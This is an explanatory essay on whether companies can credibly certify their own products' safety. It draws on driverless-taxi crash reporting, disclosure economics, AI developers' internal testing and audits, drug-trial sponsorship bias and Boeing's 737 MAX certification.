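# Can a company credibly certify the safety of a system when it controls the evidence?

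## What does it mean for a company to control its own safety evidence?

Self-certification is a company's own declaration, on which other people rely, that its system meets a safety standard. The practice is common. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and AI companies use their own tests to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release as it stands. These declarations rest on safety evidence, which is the data, tests and incident records used to support a claim that a system is safe. Very often the company itself gathers the evidence, chooses how to analyse it and decides how much of it to show. For example, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes research on its own crash record, and AI companies publish system cards, which report what a model can do and how the company tested it.

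Safety research involves four roles. The researcher designs and runs the study, the subject makes the system being studied, the funder pays for the work, and the gatekeeper decides who sees the data and what is published. Different organizations can hold these roles. When a government laboratory buys a car and crashes it into a wall, the carmaker is only the subject. When the carmaker runs the same test on its own track, it holds all four roles, and readers have to rely on its account of what happened.

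### From a bump to a safety claim

Imagine a driverless taxi brakes hard for a plastic bag, and the van behind hits its rear bumper at walking pace. Nobody needs a doctor, no air bag goes off, and both vehicles drive away. The bumper will cost about $900 to repair.

The company holds the taxi's camera footage and logs, which contain nearly everything of interest, including when the braking began, how the software classified the bag, and how closely the van was following. The van driver knows only that a taxi stopped in front of him for no reason he could see.

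An outside regulator partly decides whether the bump counts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, requires the companies it lists to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash broadly, to include any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, but companies don't have to report every crash. A company must report within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, a tow truck takes a vehicle away, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Other crashes go into a monthly report, but only if the company can reasonably expect more than $1,000 of property damage, its vehicle was the only one involved, or its vehicle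 struck the other vehicle or object. The van struck the company's vehicle and the estimate is $900, so the company doesn't have to report the bump to NHTSA, but it would if the estimate were $1,100.

The company would have had to report it at either price under the previous version of the order, as the law firm Sidley notes in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The new version took effect on 16 June 2025, so a fleet's total of reported crashes could have fallen that summer with no change in how the cars drove. NHTSA explains the change in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the scheme. It has reviewed thousands of reports since 2021 and found minor fender-benders less likely to lead to follow-up, though it concedes that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is standing still. The threshold affects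 much of the data, since nearly half of the roughly 5,400 automated-driving crashes that NHTSA expects companies to report each year belong in the monthly category.

The company may count the bump in its own research, whatever the federal rule. Its researchers decide what to count and what to compare it with. A crash count means little without exposure data, such as miles driven, which are needed to calculate a rate. NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order and has declined to start, because the order is an early-warning system for defects and was not built for "apples-to-apples" comparison. The mileage therefore usually comes from the company. Suppose its taxis drove 10 million miles and had 40 contacts of every kind, of which 15 met the federal reporting rule. The rate is 4 per million miles if all contacts count and 1.5 if only the reportable ones do. If human drivers crash at a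 rate of 3 per million miles, the fleet's rate is either a third higher than theirs or half as high. Which comparison is fair depends on which crashes the human rate includes, and a careful researcher would apply the same rule to both.

The company also chooses how to analyze the data. It might exclude all crashes in which a human driver hit a taxi from behind, since the driver behind is usually at fault. This reasonable-sounding rule would also exclude the crash in which the taxi braked for a plastic bag. The analysis also needs funding, and if no funder wants a study of needless hard braking, nobody will examine the logs for it.

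NHTSA publishes crash reports and updates them monthly, but companies may ask it to keep confidential the name of the software version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA can refuse. If the repair had cost $1,100, the public file might have shown a rear-end collision without mentioning the bag, because a company would mention the bag in the narrative. A bump that falls outside the order may still become public, since NHTSA acknowledges that some states have additional reporting requirements, and the van driver can complain to the agency or talk to a reporter. The federal order does not cover near misses, which also leave fewer traces, so the public will often hear of one only if the company chooses to release it.

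Finally, the company decides whether to send the taxis into another city. State rules on this vary considerably, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A case for expansion based on a crash rate also depends on all the earlier choices.

A company in this position still faces outside checks on what it reports. NHTSA can seek civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The agency can also compare a company's reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. An allegation from any source triggers the duty to report, even before anyone has verified it. These checks work best on events that are also recorded outside the company.

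Suppose a company tests whether its AI model would help someone build a weapon, and the model gives instructions that are half right. Company staff record the answer, decide whether it passes or fails, choose which people or older models to compare the model with, calculate a score and decide what to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of such a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

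### Publishing, claiming, checking and certifying

A company that puts its taxis' crash data online is publishing evidence. It makes a claim when it says that its taxis are safer than human drivers. Somebody else may then check the claim by recounting the crashes or asking where the benchmark came from. To certify a system is to state formally that it meets a stated requirement. Each of these can happen without the others, and a reader can easily mistake a generous release of data for a sign that someone has checked the claim.

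ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a requirement as a need or expectation that somebody has stated. The claim "our system is safe" therefore can't be certified until someone writes down what safe means. The standard also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A perfect audit could verify last year's crash rate, but it would not validate a claim that the taxis will cope with snow in a city where they have never driven.

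The standard calls the formal statement an attestation. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, which reproduces the clause, includes a note that an attestation gives no legal guarantee by itself. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US standards agency NIST, explains that testing, inspection and audit supply the evidence for an attestation but do not include one. It also classifies attestations by who issues them. An attestation by the product's maker is a supplier's declaration of conformity, and one by a body independent of both maker and user is a certification. The matrix in Standards Portal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* accordingly marks certification as not applicable to manufacturers. By these definitions "self-certification" is a contradiction in terms, but American vehicle law uses "certify" for what the maker does, and most people have adopted that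 usage.

Carnahan and Phelps also warn about the scope of standards. A coffee pot can fully meet a standard that covers only the electrical safety of its cord and still have a dangerous heating element.

### Who does the checking

First-party checking is done by the company that makes the system. Second-party checking is done by someone with a user's interest in the system, such as a buyer, and ISO/IEC also includes regulators acting for consumers in this category. Third-party checking is done by someone who neither makes nor buys the system. The line between first and third party depends on control, so an outside consultant who runs an internal audit on the company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another body's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. An outside laboratory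 could be independent and still hope for a particular result.

A third-party evaluator tests a system, usually on terms that the company accepts. For example, an evaluator might spend two weeks trying to get a model to write malware and report how often it worked. A third-party auditor uses non-public information to check the company's claims or practices against a stated standard. An auditor might read internal records to see whether the company ran the tests it promised in its policy. Brundage and colleagues treat an audit as both verifying claims and evaluating practices. They propose four grades of audit, and at the highest grade the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

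The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, sorts outside work by its purpose. Some of it confirms the company's own tests by rerunning them or reviewing the method, and some uses different methods to see whether they lead to the same conclusion. The rest supplements the company's staff with additional workers or rare expertise, which the Forum says is less about evaluating safety claims. If the company directs such work, it would count as first-party under ISO/IEC's definition. When a company reports that outside experts took part, it could mean any of these.

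### What "certify" means for a car and for an AI model

The Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, as NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) describes it, requires car manufacturers to certify that each vehicle complies with the US federal safety standards and to use "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA does not certify or approve vehicles, but it has run its own compliance tests since 1968. In Europe, an authority must verify that a vehicle meets the standards and approve it before the manufacturer may market it. The European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* compares this system, known as type approval, with the American one.

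The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, calls the American system "trust-but verify" and the European one "verify-but-trust". It argues that carmakers have a reason to build in a margin above the standard because any new car on a dealer's lot may face a surprise test. That is plausible where a standard exists and a regulator actually buys and tests cars. Carnahan and Phelps say that a supplier's declaration generally suits cases where the risk from a faulty product is low, the penalties are adequate, or bad products can be taken off the market. The risk from a faulty car is not low, so the American system depends on penalties and recalls.

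Self-certification works poorly for driverless cars. The federal standards were designed mainly around vehicles with human drivers, according to the Congressional Research Service. A manufacturer can truthfully certify a car's brakes, lamps and seat belts while giving passengers little information about how well the software drives. NHTSA relies on investigations and recalls to oversee the driving itself.

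An AI company controls more of the process than a carmaker, which certifies against a standard that the government wrote. When an AI company announces that its model is below a danger threshold, it has set the threshold, run the test and judged the result itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically work in two stages under their own safety frameworks. Internal teams first judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, for example by giving substantial help towards a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Developers involve outsiders when, and as deeply as, they think most useful, and the Forum acknowledges that technical standards for these tests are lacking.

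### Why companies do the work anyway

There is a good case for company research. The company has the logs and the engineers who know what they mean. The Frontier Model Forum makes this argument for AI, and its members benefit from it. But Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside auditing, accept a large part of it. They grant that company statements can draw on inside access that most third parties lack, and that outside judgements are often misleading. Some details should also stay confidential. A full account of how a model nearly helped with a chemical weapon, for example, would be useful to people trying to make one.

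Often the alternative to company research is no research. Few outside organisations can yet do rigorous work on the most advanced AI models, the Forum notes, and rerunning a full set of tests takes a great deal of time and computing power. If a company did not publish its vehicles' mileage, outsiders would have no reliable crash rate. Even a regulator can prefer self-reporting for some purposes. When commenters asked NHTSA to add independent verification to its crash reports, it declined, partly because verification would slow down reports that it wants while the evidence is fresh. That seems right for spotting defects early, but it leaves researchers who want to compare fleets with data that nobody has systematically verified.

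### Three different doubts

People who distrust a company's safety claim may have different worries, and addressing one may not help with another.

The company may be lying. In the invented case, someone receives the $1,100 quote and records it as $900. Fines, whistleblowers and surprise inspections are the natural remedies, since they increase the penalty for lying and the chance of getting caught.

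Or the staff may be honest and still lean towards the answer that suits them. If the repair could honestly be quoted at anything from $800 to $1,200, a team that has spent five years on the taxi will usually find the lower figure more reasonable. Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem in AI companies, where groupthink can keep people from voicing doubts and a launch date can put pressure on a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early. Fines do little here, because nobody believes they have done anything wrong. It helps more to set the rules before the data come in, or to give the judgement to someone with no stake in the launch.

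The last doubt remains even if the company is honest and its staff are unbiased. An outsider who cannot see the logs, the discarded cases or the mileage records cannot tell it from a careless company that publishes the same number. The company's good character does not remove the doubt, because the outsider cannot observe that either. Removing it requires giving the underlying records to the outsider or to someone the outsider has reason to trust. In the case of the $900 bump, NHTSA's public file would look the same whether or not the company had estimated the damage carefully.

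## Why should an outsider discount a company's own safety claim?

An outsider who can't see a company's records still has to decide how much to trust its safety claims. Economists have studied a version of this problem since at least 1981, in which a seller knows the quality of a product and a buyer doesn't. They initially concluded that the buyer has little to worry about, because a seller who can prove his claims will end up publishing all his evidence, including the bad parts, if everyone knows he has it.

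Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why using boxes of apples. A buyer knows that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may not lie, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, the buyer might guess 50. A seller with 80 apples won't accept the price of 50, so he discloses his number, as do other sellers with more than 50. The buyer then lowers his guess for the remaining boxes to about 25, which gives a seller with 40 apples a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the seller of an empty box has no reason to talk. The same reasoning applies to vague statements. The buyer should take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

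Grossman chose a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, because that seller has the most to gain from misleading people. But he also assumed that the buyer can easily check any statement after the sale. A buyer can check a diamond's weight this way, but not a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody has said what "best" means. The bare claim "our system is safe" has the same problem.

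Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can hide any of them but falsify none. The buyer does best to assume that anything missing is as bad as it could be, and the salesman's best response is to hide nothing. Milgrom suggested that the model also fits a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator. He acknowledged that the buyer must be able to verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." He noted that making the amount of data uncertain would remove this assumption, but left that for others.

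### One test, one result

Suppose a company says its driverless taxi is safe, and an outsider initially gives this a 50% chance of being true. A safe taxi passes a track test 90% of the time, and an unsafe one passes it 30% of the time. If 100 companies with safe taxis and 100 with unsafe ones each run the test once and report the result honestly, 90 safe taxis and 30 unsafe ones pass. Ninety of the 120 passes come from safe taxis, so a pass should raise the outsider's belief to 75%. Only 10 of the 80 failures come from safe taxis, so a failure should lower it to 12.5%.

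If companies can choose whether to publish their results, those that passed will publish. An outsider who knows that every company ran the test then knows that the quiet ones failed. His belief falls to 12.5%, just as it would have if they had published the failure, so they gain nothing by hiding it. This only requires that nobody can fake a pass.

Outsiders seldom know whether a company has evidence it hasn't released. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't hurt the business. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any information to release, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

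Suppose the outsider thinks there was a 50% chance that a company ran the test. Among the 100 companies with safe taxis, 50 never tested and 5 tested and failed. Among the 100 with unsafe taxis, 50 never tested and 35 tested and failed. That makes 140 companies that report nothing, 55 of them with safe taxis, so silence lowers the outsider's belief that a company's taxis are safe from 50% to only about 39%. Disclosing a failed test would lower it to about 13%, so a company that hides a failure is about three times as likely to be believed safe as one that reports it. A company that never ran a test also falls to 39%, because the outsider can't tell it apart from companies hiding failures.

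The size of the discount depends on how likely the outsider thinks it is that the company ran the test. If he puts the chance at 90% and the company reports no result, his confidence that the system is safe falls to 21%. If he puts it at 10%, his confidence barely changes, falling to 48%. A company therefore benefits when the public is unsure which tests it runs, regardless of whether the public knows the results.

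### One pass out of three

Outsiders may be less likely to ask what is missing when a company publishes a pass than when it publishes nothing. Suppose the company runs three independent analyses, each on fresh test drives, and publishes a pass if it gets one. Nearly every safe taxi will get at least one pass, but so will about 66 of the 100 unsafe ones. An outsider who knows about this practice should raise his belief that the taxi is safe only to about 60%, while one who thinks the pass was the only result will raise it to 75%.

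The company would have had much better evidence if it had published all three results:

| Passes out of three | Chance if safe | Chance if unsafe | Belief that the taxi is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 96% |
| 2 | 24.3% | 18.9% | 56% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 44.1% | 6% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 34.3% | 0.3% |

"We passed" could describe any of the top three rows. If outsiders could confirm that there were exactly three analyses, Grossman's logic would apply again. Companies with three passes would show all three, companies with two would then show both, and a single pass would support a belief of 6%. The 60% figure holds when the company can show only one result, or when nobody outside can check the count. Showing more passes doesn't make up for an unknown count. Three passes picked from ten hidden analyses support a belief of about 62%, while three out of three would support 96%.

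Readers with limited time also have reason to discount a company's safety claim. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman shows him the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he has seen. A busy reader who reads only the one-page summary of a long safety report is in much the same position.

Discounting safety claims hurts honest companies. If outsiders think a company is equally likely to have run one analysis or three, a published pass should make them about 66% confident in its safety claim. That is nine points lower than if they knew it had run only one. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* finds a similar effect in a formal model. A biased sender is strictly worse off when the receiver can't observe how much research he did, and he has to do extra research to compensate. That extra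 research can benefit society, so in some cases in the model, forcing companies to publish their results does harm.

### Selection can also help

An outsider can sometimes learn more from the best of several results than from a single honest test. Suppose someone will ride in the taxi unless his belief that it is safe drops below 10%. A single honest test cannot change his decision, because even a failure leaves his belief at 12.5%. But if he knows that the company ran three tests and has no pass to show, his belief falls to 0.3% and he refuses the ride.

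*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) analyzes a company that reports only the highest of several test scores, each equal to the true quality plus random noise. This selection inflates the reported score, but an outsider who knows how many scores there were can subtract the expected inflation. How much he learns then depends on whether the highest score varies more or less than a single random one. With bell-shaped (normal) noise, the best of ten scores varies only about 0.6 times as much as a single score, so he learns more from it. With exponential noise, where extremely high scores are more common, the best of ten varies about 1.2 times as much, so he learns less. Even with normal noise, the outsider is worse off than with a single random score if the company instead discards every score below a fixed line.

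This model assumes that the outsider correctly anticipates how the company selects its evidence, which is demanding for someone like a passenger. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played either a researcher or an evaluator. The researchers manipulated the sample much as theory predicts, but the evaluators departed significantly from the theory. Researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample, though in theory they sometimes lose by it, as one would expect if evaluators discount the evidence too little.

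The effect of selective reporting also depends on how much assurance the outsider demands. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2017), by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, models a researcher who can run two experiments and report the better one. This helps an evaluator who demands very little assurance but hurts one who demands a great deal. In the taxi example, someone who wants 70% confidence before riding would accept an honest pass, but a pass selected from three never makes him confident enough. If the taxi is safe, he misses a good ride and the company loses a customer. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis, in which both sides would gain from procedures that stop the researcher from manipulating the evidence. People often demand high assurance when safety is at stake, so companies with safe products also have a reason to want a check.

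A company can also select its evidence before testing begins, by choosing where to run the test. The 2017 paper cites Allcott's work on 111 trials of an energy-saving programme, covering over 8 million Americans. The early trials tended to take place at sites where the programme worked well, and the effect declined at later sites. Even with that many people, it was hard to predict the programme's effect on the general population. A robotaxi company that starts on wide, dry, sunny streets could honestly report figures with the same problem.

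### Which role causes which loss

The gatekeeper causes the loss from silence by hiding whether a test took place. An outsider then gives a taxi that failed its test a 39% chance of being safe, instead of the 12.5% that the failure warrants.

Confidence in the system's safety after a pass drops from 75% to 60% only if the researcher runs extra analyses and the gatekeeper withholds the failures. If an independent gatekeeper published all three results, the extra analyses would improve the evidence. If an independent researcher committed to one analysis in advance, a pass would again justify 75% confidence, though the company could still withhold a failure. The funder can prevent the test from happening by refusing to pay for it, which leaves confidence at 50%. As the subject of the test, the company knows where its system is weak, and it can avoid those weaknesses if it also chooses the test.

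A public register of planned tests, like those for drug trials, makes it harder for a company to hide bad results, even though the company still controls what it publishes. The company has to enter each test before running it, so outsiders know the test exists. If no result follows, they can lower their estimate that the system is safe to 12.5%. If the register lists three analyses and the company publishes one pass, a reader can treat the other two as failures and lower the estimate to 6%. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* supports the general idea that the more likely investors are to be informed, the worse the news has to be before a firm withholds it.

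The register may not need a rule that forces companies to publish results. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, model drug companies and find that a compulsory register plus a voluntary results database can achieve full transparency, but that companies run fewer trials. In the taxi example, if customers will ride at 50%, the company gains nothing from a test it can't hide, and a failure would ruin it. *The Whole Truth?* (2018) argues that registering and publishing every trial can leave the public worse off once companies adjust to it. One answer is to make some tests compulsory, but then someone has to decide which ones.

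A company might also get around a register by running a pilot privately and then registering only the tests it expects to pass. Some registered tests will stop for innocent reasons, such as a broken track, and if 20% do, a missing result lowers an outsider's belief in the safety claim only to about 27%. The register should therefore require an explanation for each unfinished test. It also covers only planned events, so crash records still depend on reporting rules such as NHTSA's.

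### Reputation

A company's defenders can fairly say that it has a reputation to protect. Klein and Leffler (1981) gave the standard model of this incentive in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. In Rasmusen's (1989) summary, in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers keep quality high to avoid losing the profits they expect from future prices above their costs.

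Reputation is a useful check on a company's claims when customers find out about bad quality fairly soon. Passengers will notice within a week if a driverless taxi brakes for every plastic bag. Reputation is a much weaker check when the danger is a rare disaster. Suppose an unsafe system has a 1% chance each year of a failure that the public notices, and a safe one has none. The unsafe system will get through ten years without such a failure about 90% of the time, so ten clean years should raise an outsider's belief that a system is safe only from 50% to about 53%. For most of that decade, the company can have a good reputation that it hasn't earned, and quite possibly believe that it has.

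Reputation also does little to stop a company from hiding failed tests, since a failure harms its reputation only if it becomes public. A company with an excellent reputation may even have more reason to hide a failure.

### Legal liability

The disclosure argument assumes that nobody can fake a pass, so it depends on laws that punish lying. But a company that runs three tests and publishes only one passing result has told the truth. Grossman distinguishes laws against fraud from laws that require a seller to disclose particular facts, and only the second kind would make the company publish the other two results.

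Grossman was sceptical of broad disclosure duties because a seller who fears a lawsuit over an omitted fact will disclose an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, and the buyer may end up knowing less. He saw a use for such a duty where the buyer has no idea what to ask, as with the many possible defects in a house. Most people facing a complicated automated system are in that position. Grossman also told readers to treat his case against disclosure laws with "extreme caution", because sellers will not necessarily disclose everything once disclosure costs money.

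Liability can also work without disclosure. If a seller can't prove quality but everyone can see a breakdown, the seller can promise to pay for breakdowns. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss doesn't need to explain his whole record. A fully covered buyer doesn't need to know the quality, and in Grossman's model he is right to suspect any seller who offers less. Grossman was surprised that sellers don't offer such guarantees more often. He could buy theft insurance, but not from the firm that sold burglar alarms.

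Compensation rarely covers all the harm from a safety failure. Money doesn't restore a life, and a pedestrian hit by a company's taxi never signed a contract with the company. A company worth $1 billion also has no more to lose from a $50 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one. Still, unlike reputation, a lawsuit can let an opponent search the company's files, though this normally happens after somebody has been hurt.

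### Peer review

Expert reviewers can spot a bad comparison, a missing control or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. In the taxi example, they could question whether unsafe taxis really pass only 30% of the time, which matters a lot because every other number depends on that figure. Their review guards against honest staff favouring a convenient method.

Peer reviewers examine the analysis that authors send them and rarely see the raw records. A paper that reports one passing result looks the same whether the company ran one analysis or three. Di Tillio and colleagues cite an example from Schulz's work on clinical trials. Investigators who were supposed to assign patients at random sometimes held the sealed assignment envelopes up to the light so that they could choose the next patient's treatment. Trials with poorly concealed assignments reported effects about 40% larger than properly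 randomised ones. A reviewer can ask how the investigators sealed the envelopes but can't see what they did with them. The same limit applies to Waymo's peer-reviewed papers on its own crashes.

Journals could narrow the gap by asking for registration and the underlying data, which would provide most of the added credibility.

### Admissions against interest

People tend to believe a company when it reports something that hurts it, and they are mostly right to, because a company has little reason to invent a failure. If a company says its taxi failed the track test, an outsider can adopt the 12.5% estimate without worrying about hidden analyses or flattering methods.

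Admitting one fault shouldn't make the rest of a company's report more credible. A company that admits its taxis brake too often has given no evidence about whether they detect cyclists at night. It may have admitted the smaller fault because it was about to become public anyway. It can also be hard to tell what is in a company's interest, since a warning that a product is dangerously powerful may both frighten regulators and impress customers.

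Admitting failures also puts a company at a disadvantage, which limits how many admissions outsiders will get. A company that publishes two passes and a failure leaves readers 56% confident that its system is safe. If a competitor with the same results publishes only one pass, a wary reader is 60% confident and a trusting reader is 75% confident.

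## What happened when other industries vouched for their own products?

The taxi examples used invented numbers, but the cases in this section are real. Drug companies, Boeing and Volkswagen have all vouched for their own products, and outsiders eventually saw enough of the evidence to compare it with the companies' claims.

### Drug trials

A company that develops a drug usually pays for its trials, often designs them, and may employ the people who analyse the results. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, report that the drug and device industry funds six times more clinical trials in the United States than the federal government does. They add that sponsors commonly sign publication agreements that limit the independence of academic authors. A company can therefore control both the research on its own drug and what is published about it.

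Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) examined whether industry sponsorship changes a study's findings. Their review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, is titled *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* and covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of underlying trials at more than 8,000. The results are risk ratios, which divide the share of industry-sponsored studies with some feature by the share of other studies with it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

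| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusion agrees with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 company studies would. Even if sponsorship explains the whole gap, 50 of those 64 results would have been favourable anyway, so company trials aren't worthless.

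The evidence on harms is much weaker. Only four papers compared them, and the confidence interval runs from far fewer favourable results in sponsored studies to almost three times as many. Lundh and colleagues rate this evidence as very low quality, so the best-known review of sponsorship bias is little help in judging whether companies understate the dangers of their products.

Industry studies looked no worse on the ordinary measures of quality, so a reader with a standard checklist would have had no reason to trust them less. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry and other studies in how they assigned patients at random, concealed the assignments, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Industry studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

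Research covered by Medical Xpress (2017) suggests that sponsors can influence a study through its question, design, conduct and analysis, and through selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company might test its new painkiller against a weak dose of a competitor's. Even if the trial were perfectly randomised and blinded, the new drug would have an unfair advantage.

Another, innocent explanation is that companies drop their weak drugs early and so win more of their later trials honestly. Nobody can assign sponsors to drugs at random to rule this out. But it doesn't account for the last row of the table, where industry authors' conclusions matched their own results less often, because picking better drugs shouldn't cause that.

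Animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, show the same split between results and conclusions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that company-funded experiments gave smaller effects. Yet 18 of the 19 industry studies reached conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others, though chance could explain that difference. A plausible reason for the smaller effects is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs to know if the drug works, so it has less reason to exaggerate than when it is trying to persuade doctors.

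### Registers and patient-level data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees much more of a drug's record than a doctor who reads the journals. A company that wants to sell a drug must tell the FDA which trials it plans to rely on and the main outcome each will measure. It later submits each participant's records instead of only averages. FDA statisticians can then rerun the analysis using the outcome the company chose beforehand.

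*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals published. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of them. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published as negative. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% succeeded, while the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

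The same companies had paid for and run the trials in both counts, so the gap between the FDA's files and the journals arose in publication. Each drug still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials, but the published effect was about a third larger than the one in the FDA's data.

Public trial registers give everyone some of the information the FDA already had. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered before the first patient enrolled, and a 2007 US law made registration mandatory for many trials. Each entry states the trial's main outcome in advance, so readers can check whether the researchers later switched to a more favorable one.

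*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) offers evidence that registering trials matters. Kaplan and Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. From 2000, when researchers began registering their trials, only 2 of 25 did. About half of the later trials still found a benefit on some other outcome, which researchers might have presented as the main one if the trial had not been registered.

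Comparing two periods can't isolate the effect of registration, because ordinary heart care also improved, leaving less room for new treatments to add a benefit. And because the government funded these trials, they show that researchers without a product to sell also benefit from constraints.

Registering a trial's planned outcomes only helps if somebody compares them with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) did so for 67 trials in five top journals and found that 58 had misreported their planned outcomes. The journals' editors and reviewers had access to the plans but missed or accepted the changes.

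Clinical trial protocols are now much easier to get than the data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The full protocol was available for 359 of them, but the paper classes the data as available to others for only 5. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Successful trials attract more citations, so these percentages are probably higher than in drug research generally. Trials with available protocols favoured the sponsor about as often as the rest, which suggests that publishing a protocol does little to stop sponsors from choosing questions likely to favour their products.

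### How Boeing employees came to act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, but it lacks the staff to check every part, so it lets Boeing do some of the checking under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a View from the Wing blog post that defends this delegation, counts roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing.

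The FAA sets the safety requirements and decides which tasks to hand over to Boeing. Boeing's engineers then design the system and produce the data. A separate group of Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, decides whether the data meet the requirements. Boeing pays their salaries, but they legally represent the FAA when they make these decisions. The FAA audits their unit and remains legally responsible for approving the design.

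Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general's office (DOT OIG, 2020). It applied for an amended certificate because the plane was a new version of a model that the FAA had first certified in 1967. By late 2013, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification projects to Boeing, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and it had delegated all of them by the time it approved the plane in March 2017.

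The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and positioned differently, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

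### What the FAA didn't hear about MCAS

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS, an automated flight-control system, activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA knew about the test, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency. These findings are from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

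In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They warned in their minutes that presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan. In 2015 a representative asked whether one failed sensor could trigger MCAS, and in 2016 a representative raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing didn't properly address the 2016 concerns, and the representative didn't pass them on to the FAA.

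Boeing made MCAS on the 737 Max more powerful in March 2016, during test flights, so that it could move the nose further at low speed. The company did not send the FAA documents detailing the change. *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it but key certification engineers did not. A revised Boeing hazard assessment concluded that a pilot who took more than 10 seconds to react would be unable to regain control. Boeing assumed pilots would react in four seconds, and it did not send the FAA that assessment either.

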